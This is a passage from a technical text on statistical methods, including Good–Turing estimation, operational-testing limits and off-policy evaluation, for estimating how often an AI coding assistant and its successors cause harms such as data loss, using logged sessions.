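Minor harms can also help a developer estimate how much remains undiscovered. The method is Good–Turing estimation, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to *STADS* (2018), a work that applies it to software testing. The developer sorts $m$ recorded failures into types and counts the types that occurred exactly once, $m_1$. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of an unseen type is

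$$\frac{m_1}{m}$$

Suppose that 12 types occurred exactly once among the 190 minor harms. The chance that the next minor harm will be of a new type is then about 12/190, or 6.3%. Per session, the chance is about 12 in 100,000, so a new type should appear about once every 8,300 sessions.

The reason this works is that types seen once are a guide to types just missed. If a type makes up a share $r_i$ of all failures, the chance of seeing it exactly once among $m$ failures is $m r_i (1-r_i)^{m-1}$. Adding this up over all types and dividing by $m$ gives

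$$\sum_i r_i (1-r_i)^{m-1}$$

Each term is the chance that a type is absent from $m-1$ failures and then turns up in the next one. The estimate is therefore correct on average for a log with one failure fewer, and slightly too high for the actual log. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) confirmed this on simulated populations of software bugs, where the average estimate was never below the true value. Even when a sample contained every bug, the estimate stayed above zero, because bugs seen only once still counted towards it.

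An estimator that is right on average can still give an imprecise single estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about $0.61/m$. With $m = 190$ failures, that is a root-mean-square error of nearly 6 percentage points, about as large as the estimate itself.

The estimate also depends on how finely graders divide failures into types, because finer divisions produce more types that occur only once. Rahman and colleagues had two models sort agents' mistakes into 10 broad families and 88 detailed categories. The models agreed fairly well on the families (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but poorly on the detailed categories (0.30). Two graders could therefore get quite different estimates from the same log.

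A type seen once or twice may still be too rare to study. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to estimate how much of a system's use falls in situations with fewer examples than a chosen minimum. Neither version measures severity, so the unseen 6.3% could all be trivial annoyances or could include the first irrecoverable data loss.

### The limits of operating experience

Engineers met these limits decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a flight-control system whose probability of failure on a 10-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected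 wait to 114 years.

Developers of agents are better placed because many copies of an agent run at once, so a popular product can quickly accumulate three million sessions. If none of those sessions contained a failure, they would be enough to support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate. A limit of one in a billion would require three billion sessions without a failure, all from an unchanged agent.

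Fixing each failure as it appears does not remove the difficulty, because the common faults tend to show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which only more running can rule out.

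Adding a backup helps in practice, but it is hard to measure how much. Suppose an agent attempts a destructive command once in 1,000 sessions and a separate classifier misses one such command in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one disaster in a million sessions, but this is valid only if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. A command that is hard for the agent to judge may be hard for the classifier too. To measure how often both fail at once, the developer needs as much data as for any other event that rare.

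Littlewood and Strigini make the same case in terms of belief. They start with an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

So after 100,000 clean sessions, the coding assistant would have an even chance of completing another 100,000 without a failure, but only a 1% chance of completing 10 million. Much more confidence than this would have to come from something other than the log.

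Developers usually know something beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when an event has not yet occurred, people should use such knowledge openly rather than try to be conservative, because different ways of representing ignorance lead to conflicting advice.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how prior evidence changes the number of miles a self-driving car must drive to demonstrate its safety. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a car needs 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show at 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. The requirement fell to 69 million miles when Zhao and colleagues assumed that engineers were already 90% confident the car was a hundred times safer than a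 human driver, but rose to 476 million when they assumed only 10% confidence.

Fewer clean miles are needed because raising confidence from 90% to 95% only requires roughly doubling the odds, from 9:1 to 19:1. In the least favourable case that fits the engineers' beliefs, the car is either a hundred times safer than a human or only just as bad as the limit. Each clean mile shifts the odds slightly towards the safer possibility.

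The same calculation applies to the coding assistant. Suppose the developer wants to claim at most one data loss in a million sessions and is already 90% confident that the rate is no more than one in 100 million. About 755,000 clean sessions would raise confidence in the claim to 95%, compared with three million under the rule of three. The 100,000 sessions in the log would raise it only from 90% to 90.9%, so almost all of the final confidence would come from the prior evidence.

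That evidence therefore has to be good. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from a simple safety system, separate from the machine-learning parts, that engineers can verify by conventional means. For a coding assistant, this might be a program that copies files before the assistant deletes them. Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical about relying on a developer's track record. If five earlier products all met a demanding target and nothing else is known, their formula gives the next one a 6 in 7 chance of meeting it, which is far too weak to support a claim of one in a million.

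Looking back on their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stressed that they had never proposed one numerical limit for all systems. The reliability claim a developer can support depends on the system and the available evidence. They added that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about whether the checker recognises failures more important. Developers with large agent logs are in a similar position because they have plenty of sessions but an imperfect grader.

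Prior evidence also has to remain valid after the system is updated. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million miles without a failure and calculated how many more miles its next version would need. If engineers were certain that the new version was no less safe, it would need none. If they were 99% confident, it would need about 19 million, and if they were 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's requirement because the engineers no longer have direct grounds for believing that the car is a hundred times safer than a human, only a belief that it is probably no worse than its predecessor.

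## Estimating a new agent's behaviour by reweighting old logs

A count from a log measures the behaviour of the agent that produced the log. To forecast how a successor would behave on the same traffic, a developer can give more weight to sessions in which the old agent took an action that the successor would take more often, and less weight to the rest. Suppose the coding assistant's successor would ask before running half of the risky commands and run the other half directly. The old assistant ran only 10% directly, so each of those sessions gets a weight of five.

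Statisticians call this importance sampling. Researchers adapted it to logged decisions in fields such as advertising and medicine, where testing a bad policy on real people can waste money or harm patients.

### From one average to another

Take sessions with a single decision. A request $x$ arrives, the agent takes action $a$, and the outcome $z$ is 1 if a minor harm follows and 0 if not. Let $\pi_0$ be the logging policy, $\pi_1$ the target policy, and $g(x,a)$ the average outcome when action $a$ follows request $x$. The new agent's harm rate is

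$$V(\pi_1) = \sum_x d(x) \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid x)\, g(x,a)$$

Multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over the old agent's sessions:

$$V(\pi_1) = \sum_x d(x) \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_1(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\, g(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\,w z\,], \qquad w = \frac{\pi_1(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}$$

Here $w$ is the importance weight. The log is a sample of the old agent's sessions, so the developer can estimate the right-hand side by averaging over the $n$ records:

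$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_i$$

This is called inverse propensity scoring because it divides by the propensity $\pi_0(a \mid x)$. It is unbiased, meaning its average over many possible logs equals the true rate.

For the coding assistant, the weights are $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and $0.5/0.1 = 5$:

| Action | Old agent | New agent | Weight | Minor harms in the log | Harms after weighting |
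|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the user first | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 90 | 50 |
| Runs the command directly | 10% | 50% | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Total | | | | 190 | 550 |

Without exposing any users to the new assistant, the developer can estimate its harm rate at 550 in 100,000, or 0.55%, nearly three times the 0.19% in the log. The standard error is about 0.05 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.45% to 0.65%.

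A log may also mix traces from several versions of an agent. Reweighting can handle this in principle, because each record's weight can be based on the version that produced it. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) sets up the problem this way, labelling each logged session with the policy that generated it.

### What the estimate assumes

Reweighting first requires overlap, which means the old agent must sometimes take every action the new one would take. If the old agent never takes some of those actions, the log has no records of them to reweight, and the estimate omits their effects without warning. Thomas and colleagues prove that, for scores that are never negative, this omission can only lower the expected estimate. That error is cautious when the score measures something good, such as sales, but it makes the new agent look safer than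 it is when the score is a harm rate.

The propensities must also be right. If the developer believed that the old assistant ran 5% of commands directly instead of 10%, the weights would become 0.53 and 10, and the estimate would nearly double to 1.05%. The developer can check for this kind of mistake by averaging the weights. Setting every outcome to 1 in the identity above gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w] = 1$, so the average should be about 1. With the wrong propensities, it is 1.47.

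The third assumption is that the log contains everything that influenced both the old agent's choice and the outcome. In the running example, the assistant was no more likely to ask when a command was more dangerous. Suppose instead that 10,000 of the 100,000 commands were especially dangerous, and that the assistant ran only 100 of these directly, causing 20 harms. It ran 9,900 of the other 90,000 directly, causing 80. The totals are the same as before, so a developer whose log does not distinguish the dangerous commands would still calculate a harm rate of 0.55%. But a successor that runs half of all commands directly would run 5,000 of the dangerous ones and cause about 1,000 harms from those alone, bringing its true rate to 1.41%.

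If the log does mark the dangerous commands, the developer can use separate propensities, and each of the 20 harms gets a weight of 50. The weighted total is then the correct 1.41%. A language model chooses its actions from its input and some random numbers, so a log with the complete input meets this assumption for the model's own choices. It may not meet it for people's choices, such as when a user refuses a command because of something that happened in a meeting.

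Finally, users and tools must react the same way to both agents, because the weights contain only the agents' probabilities. If people who see half as many permission requests read each one more carefully, the 0.1% harm rate after a request would fall and the estimated harm rate would be too high.

### The effective sample size

Reweighting uses up data. A few heavily weighted records determine much of the result, so the estimate is noisier than the size of the log suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted ones. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use the standard formula:

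$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The coding assistant's weights sum to 100,000. Their squares sum to $90{,}000 \times 0.309 + 10{,}000 \times 25 \approx 277{,}800$, so the effective sample size is 36,000 out of 100,000.

The effective sample size slightly overstates the precision here because its formula uses only the weights, and most of the harms are in the heavily weighted sessions. Accounting for that, the estimate is about as precise as a count from 22,000 live sessions of the new assistant. The effective sample size can also be high when overlap is poor, and Landesberg and Narayan found reweighting unreliable for language-model responses even when the effective sample size exceeded 80%.

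### Steadier weights

One common adjustment is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of the logged outcomes, so it always lies between the smallest and largest of them. The plain estimate has no such limit and can give a harm rate above 100%. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) explains that the self-normalised estimate is steadier because an unusually large weight appears in the denominator as well as the numerator. In the example, the weights already sum to 100,000, so the estimate is still 0.55%.

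This makes the estimate somewhat biased in small samples. With one record, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the old agent's recorded outcome. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) describes the same pattern in a related estimator, whose expected value starts at the old policy's performance and moves towards the new policy's as records accumulate. If the new agent is more dangerous than the old one, a small log will therefore tend to make it look safer than it is.

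Clipping, also called truncation, puts a ceiling $c$ on each weight:

$$\hat V_{\text{clip}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \min(w_i, c)\, z_i$$

Clipping the weights at 2 reduces the standard error of the coding assistant's estimated harm rate from 0.05 to 0.02 percentage points, but it also makes the estimate much less accurate, lowering it from 0.55% to 0.25%. Because harms cannot be negative, clipping always lowers the estimated harm rate. The reduction is largest for actions that the new agent would take far more often than the old one, which are usually the actions the developer is worried about.

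### Predicting the outcome instead

The direct method avoids weights. The developer trains a model $\hat g(x,a)$ on the log to predict the outcome of an action, then averages its predictions over the actions the new agent would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid x_i)\, \hat g(x_i, a)$$

In the simplest version of the example, the model would learn harm rates of 0.1% for asking and 1% for running, which again average 0.55%. The methods give different estimates when requests vary and the model has to generalise from one kind to another. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the model is fitted without regard to the new policy. It may be accurate for the commands the old assistant usually ran, such as deleting temporary files, and inaccurate for those only its successor would run.

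For language models, the direct method and weighting also differ in practice. The direct method only requires sampling responses from the new model, as Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) note in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, while weighting requires the probability that the new model would have given each logged response.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it:

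$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left[\, \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid x_i)\, \hat g(x_i, a) + w_i \big( z_i - \hat g(x_i, a_i) \big) \right]$$

The term in round brackets is the model's error on a session whose outcome is known. If the model is perfect, these errors average out to zero. When the propensities are right, the weighted errors correct the prediction exactly on average, however bad the model is. Dudík and colleagues show that when both are somewhat wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors, which is small if each error is small.

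Suppose the developer's model predicts a 0.8% harm rate for commands run directly, instead of the true 1%, and the developer also believes the old assistant ran 12.5% of commands directly, instead of the true 10%. The direct method and inverse propensity scoring then both give about 0.45%. The doubly robust estimate is 0.53%, much closer to the true 0.55%. It starts from the model's prediction of 0.45% and adds a correction of 0.08 percentage points. The correction comes from the 10,000 sessions where the old assistant ran commands directly, which have a weight of 4 each and a harm rate 0.2 percentage points higher than predicted.

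To test the doubly robust estimator against known answers, Dudík and colleagues turned nine public classification datasets into artificial logs. For each example, they picked a label at random and revealed only whether it was correct, as if an agent had tried one action and seen one result. They then estimated the error rate of a separately trained classifier. The doubly robust estimate had the smallest error on seven datasets and tied with inverse propensity scoring on an eighth. The direct method was biased by 6 to 28 percentage points because its linear model fitted the data badly.

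The correction helps less with rare harms because it reduces the noise from which action the old agent happened to take, but not the noise in whether harm follows. If a model correctly predicts a 1% chance of harm and the harm happens, the remaining error is 0.99, almost as large as the original outcome of 1. For the coding assistant, even a perfect model of the two harm rates would reduce the standard error by less than 1%. A more detailed model could reduce the error further if it could predict which particular commands would cause harm.

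Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, also require that the records used in the estimate have not influenced the target policy or the outcome model. A developer can meet this requirement for the outcome model by splitting the log, training the model on one half and evaluating on the other, then swapping the halves. Meeting it for the target policy is a problem for any company that trains its next agent on its deployment traces. The new agent may have learned to repeat the logged actions that turned out well, in which case the estimate will be too high.

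### What happens over long sessions

An agent usually makes many decisions in one session. The importance weight of a whole trace is the product of the ratios at each step:

$$\rho_{1:T} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_1(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Suppose every session contains 20 risky commands instead of one, and each assistant decides each time with the same probabilities as before, whatever happened earlier. One decision leaves 36% of the data useful. Because the decisions are independent, these shares multiply, so 20 decisions leave $0.36^{20}$, or about one part in a billion.

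| Decisions in the weight | Effective sample size from 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 |
| 2 | 12,960 |
| 5 | 605 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.0001 |

Each figure is the number of sessions divided by the average squared weight. By the last figure, the developer would need about 750 million sessions to expect the equivalent of one session from the new assistant.

The reason is that the two assistants produce different kinds of session. The new assistant would typically run about ten of the 20 commands directly. Only seven in a million of the old assistant's sessions contain ten or more direct runs, so a log of 100,000 sessions will probably contain one or none. A trace with exactly ten direct runs has a weight of about 27,000. A harm in that one trace would add 27 percentage points to the estimated share of sessions with a harm.

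The effective sample size shrinks faster the more the agents differ. If the successor ran 12% of commands directly instead of 50%, the effective sample size after 20 decisions would still be about 91,500. Reweighting whole sessions is therefore more promising for a small change to a permission rule than for a new model that behaves differently at every step.

Part of the waste is avoidable. A harm at the third command cannot depend on what the assistant decided at the fourth, so its weight need not include later decisions. Precup and colleagues used this to define per-decision weights. With $z_t$ for the harm at step $t$, the estimate of total harm per session is

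$$\hat V_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho^{(i)}_{1:t}\, z^{(i)}_t$$

The estimate remains unbiased and is usually less noisy. As the table shows, the effective sample size is usable for harms at the first or second command, but harms at the twentieth are as hard to estimate as before.

Jiang and Li extended the doubly robust idea to sequences. Let $\hat q(h_t, a_t)$ be a model's prediction of all harm from step $t$ onwards after action $a_t$, and let $\hat v(h_t)$ be the average of these predictions over the new agent's possible actions. The estimate works backwards from the end of each trace, starting with $D_{T+1} = 0$:

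$$D_t = \hat v(h_t) + \rho_t \big( z_t + D_{t+1} - \hat q(h_t, a_t) \big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio for step $t$ alone, and the final estimate is the average of $D_1$ over all traces. If the model always predicts zero, the estimator reduces to per-decision weighting. In a standard 100-step simulated task where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the new estimator was more accurate than both the plain and self-normalised versions of per-decision weighting.

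Even with a good model, the difficulty remains if the environment is unpredictable. The same command may succeed one day and fail the next, so the term in brackets is rarely zero, and large weights multiply it. Thomas and Brunskill built a small test problem in which the model quickly became accurate but outcomes stayed random, and the model alone gave more accurate estimates than the doubly robust estimator. In another test problem, the model could not represent the environment properly, so its error stopped falling with more data, while the error of their self-normalised doubly robust estimator kept shrinking.

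They therefore proposed a blend, called MAGIC, that uses importance weights for the first few steps and the model for the rest. It calculates an estimate for each of several cut-off points, then averages them in proportions chosen to minimise the estimated squared error, which combines bias and variance. In their tests, MAGIC usually came close to the better of the two methods, and beat both on a problem where the model was inaccurate only in the early part of each session. The tests were small, including a four-by-four grid. For an agent with long sessions, a blend would have to switch to the model after a handful of decisions, and its forecast for the rest of the session would be only as accurate as the model.

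### Weighting situations instead of histories

The collapse in the 20-command example is partly an artefact of multiplying ratios across commands. No decision affects the next, so the developer could instead estimate the harm per command by treating the log as two million separate decisions, each with a weight of 0.56 or 5.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, generalise this shortcut. They assume that each step has a "state", a summary of the situation that makes the earlier history irrelevant to what happens next. Let $d_0(s)$ and $d_1(s)$ be the shares of time that the old and new agents spend in state $s$. The new agent's average harm per step is then

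$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[ \frac{d_1(s)}{d_0(s)} \cdot \frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} \cdot z \right]$$

The weight contains only two ratios, however long the session is. Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an agent moving around a ring of states. The old policy usually moves clockwise, and the new one moves anticlockwise with the same probability. Almost every long history is far more likely under one policy than the other, so weights on whole histories explode. But both policies visit every state equally often, so the first ratio, which compares those visit frequencies, is always 1.

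In general the developer does not know $d_1$, because the new agent has never run. Liu and colleagues recover the ratio $u(s) = d_1(s)/d_0(s)$ from a balance condition. For every state $s'$, averaging over the logged steps that lead into it,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[ u(s)\, \frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - u(s') \,\middle|\, s' \right] = 0$$

In words, the weighted arrivals in a state must match the state's weight. A log seldom contains many different routes into exactly the same state, so the method fits $u$ by minimising the worst violation of the condition over a large family of test functions.

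For agents built on language models, the hard part is choosing a state. The next action can depend on anything earlier in the conversation, so only the whole history is guaranteed to be a complete summary. But two long traces almost never share the same history, and using it as the state turns the ratio $d_1/d_0$ back into the product of step ratios that the method was meant to avoid. A shorter summary, such as which files are open and whether a backup exists, would make the calculation feasible. If it omits something that matters, such as an instruction the user gave an hour ago, the estimate will be biased.

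Jiang and Li show that no cleverer formula can get around this. They consider a setting in which the state is the entire history and nothing else is known about the environment, with harm scored only at the end. Any unbiased estimator then has a variance per trace of at least

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T+1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[ \rho_{1:t-1}^2 \,\mathrm{Var}_t\big(V(h_t)\big) \right]$$

where $V(h_t)$ is the expected final outcome once the agent has reached history $h_t$, and $\mathrm{Var}_t$ measures how much the latest response from users or tools changes that expectation. In the coding example the average of $\rho_{1:t}^2$ is $2.78^t$, so the minimum grows exponentially as long as late events can still affect the outcome. A developer can get below it only by accepting some bias or by assuming something about the environment, and the estimate is then only as credible as the assumption.

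### Upper limits on harm

Before releasing the new assistant, a developer would want to know how high its harm rate could plausibly be, as well as the best estimate. Hoeffding's inequality gives one answer. If no weighted outcome can exceed $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$V(\pi_1) \le \hat V_{\text{IPS}} + b \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For the coding assistant with one decision per session, $b$ is 5 and the 95% upper limit is 2.5%. An inequality that also uses how much the weighted outcomes vary in the log gives a limit of 0.73%. With 20 decisions per session, $b$ becomes $5^{20}$, about 95 trillion, and both limits are uninformative because they are far above 100%.

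Thomas and colleagues ran into this problem in a 20-step version of the car task. They had 100,000 logged runs and a score between 0 and 1, where higher was better. The weighted scores averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but in theory one could have reached 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of minus 5.8 million on the new policy's performance, and the inequality based on variation gave minus 130,000.

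They solved this by capping the weighted scores at a threshold of around 100. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower limit on the capped average is also a lower limit on the real one. They chose the threshold using a twentieth of the data and calculated the limit from the rest, which gave 0.154. In a simulation of web advertising with 20 decisions per user, the same method needed two million logged sessions to show with 95% confidence that a new policy would earn more clicks than the old one. The true improvement was from 0.0765 to 0.086 clicks per session. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used such limits in an algorithm that proposes new policies and bounds the probability of proposing one that performs below a level the user chooses.

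The cap is safe for a lower limit on something good, so a developer who wants an upper limit on harm has to score each session 1 if it ends without harm and find a lower limit on the share of harmless sessions. The resulting limit can be very weak. With a cap of 2 on the coding assistant's weights, the weighted share of harmless sessions is only 69.75%. The missing weight counts as possible harm, so the developer could not rule out a harm rate of 30%.

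### The bad tail of outcomes

A harm rate treats an hour of lost work and a month of lost work alike. If the log records the size of each loss, a developer can estimate the whole distribution of losses under the new agent. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, do this for single decisions by weighting the share of records at or below each level of loss $\ell$:

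$$\hat F(\ell) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i w_i\, \mathbf{1}\{\text{loss}_i \le \ell\}$$

The developer can calculate many measures of risk at once from this curve. One is conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. It can differ greatly between two agents with the same average loss if one causes frequent small losses and the other occasional disasters.

Huang and colleagues also bound the error of the curve. If $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight and $w_2$ the average squared weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimated curve, with values above 1 cut down to 1, is everywhere within

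$$\varepsilon = \frac{4 w_{\max} \ln(4/\delta)}{n} + 2 \sqrt{\frac{2 w_2 \ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the true one. For the coding assistant, $w_{\max}$ is 5 and $w_2$ is 2.78, so $\varepsilon$ is about 3.2 percentage points. This is a respectable guarantee for the distribution as a whole and a poor one for harms that occur in 0.55% of sessions.

The guarantee for the tail is weaker still. If no loss can exceed $L$, the error in conditional value at risk can be as large as $\varepsilon L/\alpha$. For the worst 1% of sessions, this bound is 3.2 times the largest possible loss, which is too large to be informative. The developer would need about 100 million sessions to guarantee an error below a tenth of that loss. Actual errors are usually smaller than such guarantees, but the experiments by Huang and colleagues covered the worst half of outcomes, so they give little idea of how the method performs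 on the worst 1%.

Reweighting also cannot add outcomes that are missing from the log. The coding assistant's log contains no irrecoverable data loss, so every weighted estimate of that rate is zero. A version of the rule of three still gives an upper limit. The old assistant's limit was 3 in 100,000. In the worst case, all of that risk comes from commands it ran directly, which have a weight of 5, so the limit for the successor with one decision per session is 15 in 100,000.

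If the log did contain one data loss, the estimate would depend heavily on whether the assistant had asked first. A loss after asking would count as 0.56 in 100,000, and a loss after running the command directly would count as 5. The difference is larger for actions the old assistant rarely took. Suppose it deletes a backup without asking in 1 of every 1,000 cases where it could, and its successor would do so in half. One harmful session of this kind has a weight of 500 and adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimated harm rate, almost as much as all 190 minor harms after weighting. Without that session, the log would contain no sign of the problem.

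The estimator is still unbiased, because the many logs that give too low an estimate are balanced by a few that give one far too high. But the developer has only one log, so their estimate could be far off. Before trusting it, the developer should read the heavily weighted traces, since a grader's false alarm would count 500 times and a propensity that was really 1 in 500 would halve the weight. Clipping the weight to 50 would make the estimate look steadier, but it would remove nine-tenths of the weight from the only evidence that the successor destroys backups.

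## When the old agent never did what the new one would do

If the old coding assistant had never deleted a backup without asking, the log would contain no such session to give a weight of 500, and overlap would fail. Large weights are a milder problem because a longer log contains more examples of the rare action, so the weighted estimate settles on the right answer. If the old agent never took the action, the estimate settles on a wrong answer as the log grows.

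Suppose that in 1% of sessions, the successor does something new and discards the user's recent changes to get a clean start before running the command. Half the times it does this, the user loses an hour of work. In the other 99% of sessions, the successor asks and runs the command equally often.

| Action | Old agent | New agent | Weight | Harms after weighting | True harms in 100,000 sessions |
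|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the user first | 90% | 49.5% | 0.55 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Runs the command directly | 10% | 49.5% | 4.95 | 495 | 495 |
| Discards changes, then runs | 0% | 1% | None | 0 | 500 |
| Total | | | | 544.5 | 1,044.5 |

Reweighting gives a harm rate of 0.54%, about half the true 1.04%. The new action has no logged sessions to weight, so its term drops out, which is equivalent to assuming the action is harmless. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead gives 0.55%, which amounts to assuming the new action is as harmful as the average of the others.

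The usual check, whether the weights average about 1, gives little warning because here they average 0.99. In a log of 100,000 sessions, chance typically moves the average by about 0.004, so a careful developer might notice the shortfall. In a log of 10,000 sessions, chance moves it by 0.013, which would hide the shortfall.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the general formula. Let $U(x)$ be the set of actions that the old agent never takes on request $x$. The error of the weighted estimate, averaged over many possible logs, is

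$$\text{bias} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a \in U(x)} \pi_1(a \mid x)\, g(x,a)\Big]$$

This error is the negative of the harm from the unseen actions. In the example it is $-0.01 \times 0.5$, or minus 0.5 percentage points. Clipping and other ways of steadying the weights cannot remove it, because they only reduce noise. Without the harm rate $g$, the same sum is called the support divergence, $D$, which is the share of the new agent's actions that the old agent would never take. Here $D$ is 1%, and the average weight is $1 - D$ in expectation.

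A tiny probability can look the same as zero in a single log. If the old assistant discarded changes once in 10 million sessions, the estimator would again be right on average, but about 99 in 100 logs of this size would contain no such session and give an estimate of 0.54%.

The error matters more when a developer uses weighted estimates to choose between candidates, because the estimates omit the most harm for the candidate with the most unseen actions. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards that applies equally to harm rates. Suppose one policy causes harm 10% of the time and another 70%. If the second takes unseen actions in 60% of cases and all of them cause harm, its estimate counts only the remaining 10%, so the two policies look equally good. An algorithm that trains a new policy on the log can then return the worse one even with unlimited data.

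### Bounds for the unseen part

A developer can avoid the hidden assumption by reporting a range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the new policy's value into a part that the log can identify and a part that it cannot. For a harm rate, this gives

$$V(\pi_1) = V_{\text{seen}} + D\,h, \qquad 0 \le h \le 1$$

where $V_{\text{seen}}$ is the contribution of actions that the old agent sometimes took and $h$ is the average harm rate of the unseen ones. The log says nothing about $h$, so the successor's harm rate lies between 0.54% (if discarding changes never causes harm) and 1.54% (if it always does). Each end also has a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. As with the refused commands, more data would reduce that error but would not bring the two ends closer together.

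The harm the developer fears most is irrecoverable data loss. When the successor only asked or ran, the rule of three gave an upper limit of 15 losses in 100,000 sessions. With the new action in 1% of sessions, the limit rises to about 1,015 in 100,000, because the log has no examples of that action to rule out a loss every time it is taken.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption. Khan and colleagues assume that an action's average outcome changes gradually from one situation to the next. An action's harm rates in any two situations can differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the situations, where the analyst chooses both $L$ and how to measure distance.

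Suppose the unseen 1% consists of deleting 2 GB folders without asking. The old assistant did this only for folders up to 1 GB, and the harm rate at 1 GB was 1%. If each extra gigabyte can change the harm rate by at most 5 percentage points, the rate at 2 GB is at most 6%. The range for the overall harm rate then shrinks to between 0.54% and 0.60%. Repeating the calculation with several values of this limit, $L$, shows how much the conclusion depends on it. But we cannot confirm from the log that the harm rate changes gradually beyond 1 GB. If the computer's recycle bin rejects anything over 1.5 GB, the harm rate jumps at that size and the narrow range is wrong.

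This approach also needs records of the same action in other situations. The old assistant never discarded a user's changes in any situation, so assuming that harm changes gradually between situations doesn't limit how harmful that action could be. The developer would have to make a stronger assumption about how similar actions compare.

Sachdeva and colleagues examine three other responses. One is to predict the outcomes of unseen actions with a model and add the predictions to the weighted estimate. The direct method and the doubly robust estimator also use a model to predict outcomes, but the doubly robust estimator cannot correct the prediction for an action that has no records. If the model treats discarding changes like any other direct run, it predicts 1% harm and the estimate is 0.55%.

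Another response is to forbid the new agent from doing anything the old one never did. If the new action is blocked and its share is divided equally between the other two, 0.55% is the correct figure for the restricted successor. But the restriction also blocks any new action that is safer than the old ones. The harness must also determine what the old agent might have done at every decision, and after several rounds of updates this means checking every earlier policy.

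The third response, which they found particularly effective for training, is to consider only policies with a small support divergence. This is easy for a developer choosing among many possible permission rules. If the developer has already trained a new model, a large divergence shows only that the log is the wrong evidence for judging that model.

### Why free text makes this the normal case

The example has three actions, but a language model's action is a text, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Most models give nearly every text some tiny probability, so overlap may hold in theory. It still fails in practice because two models rarely write the same long text.

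Small differences between the old and new models accumulate with each token (often a fragment of a word) that the new model writes. Landesberg and Narayan measure the difference by $\delta$, the average logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for each of these tokens to the old model's. Over $L$ tokens the logarithms add up to $L\delta$, so a typical response from the new model is about $e^{L\delta}$ times more probable under the new model than under the old. If $\delta = 0.03$, this factor is about 20 for 100 tokens and 3.3 million for 500 tokens. An agent that edits files and reads error messages can write far more than 500 tokens in a session.

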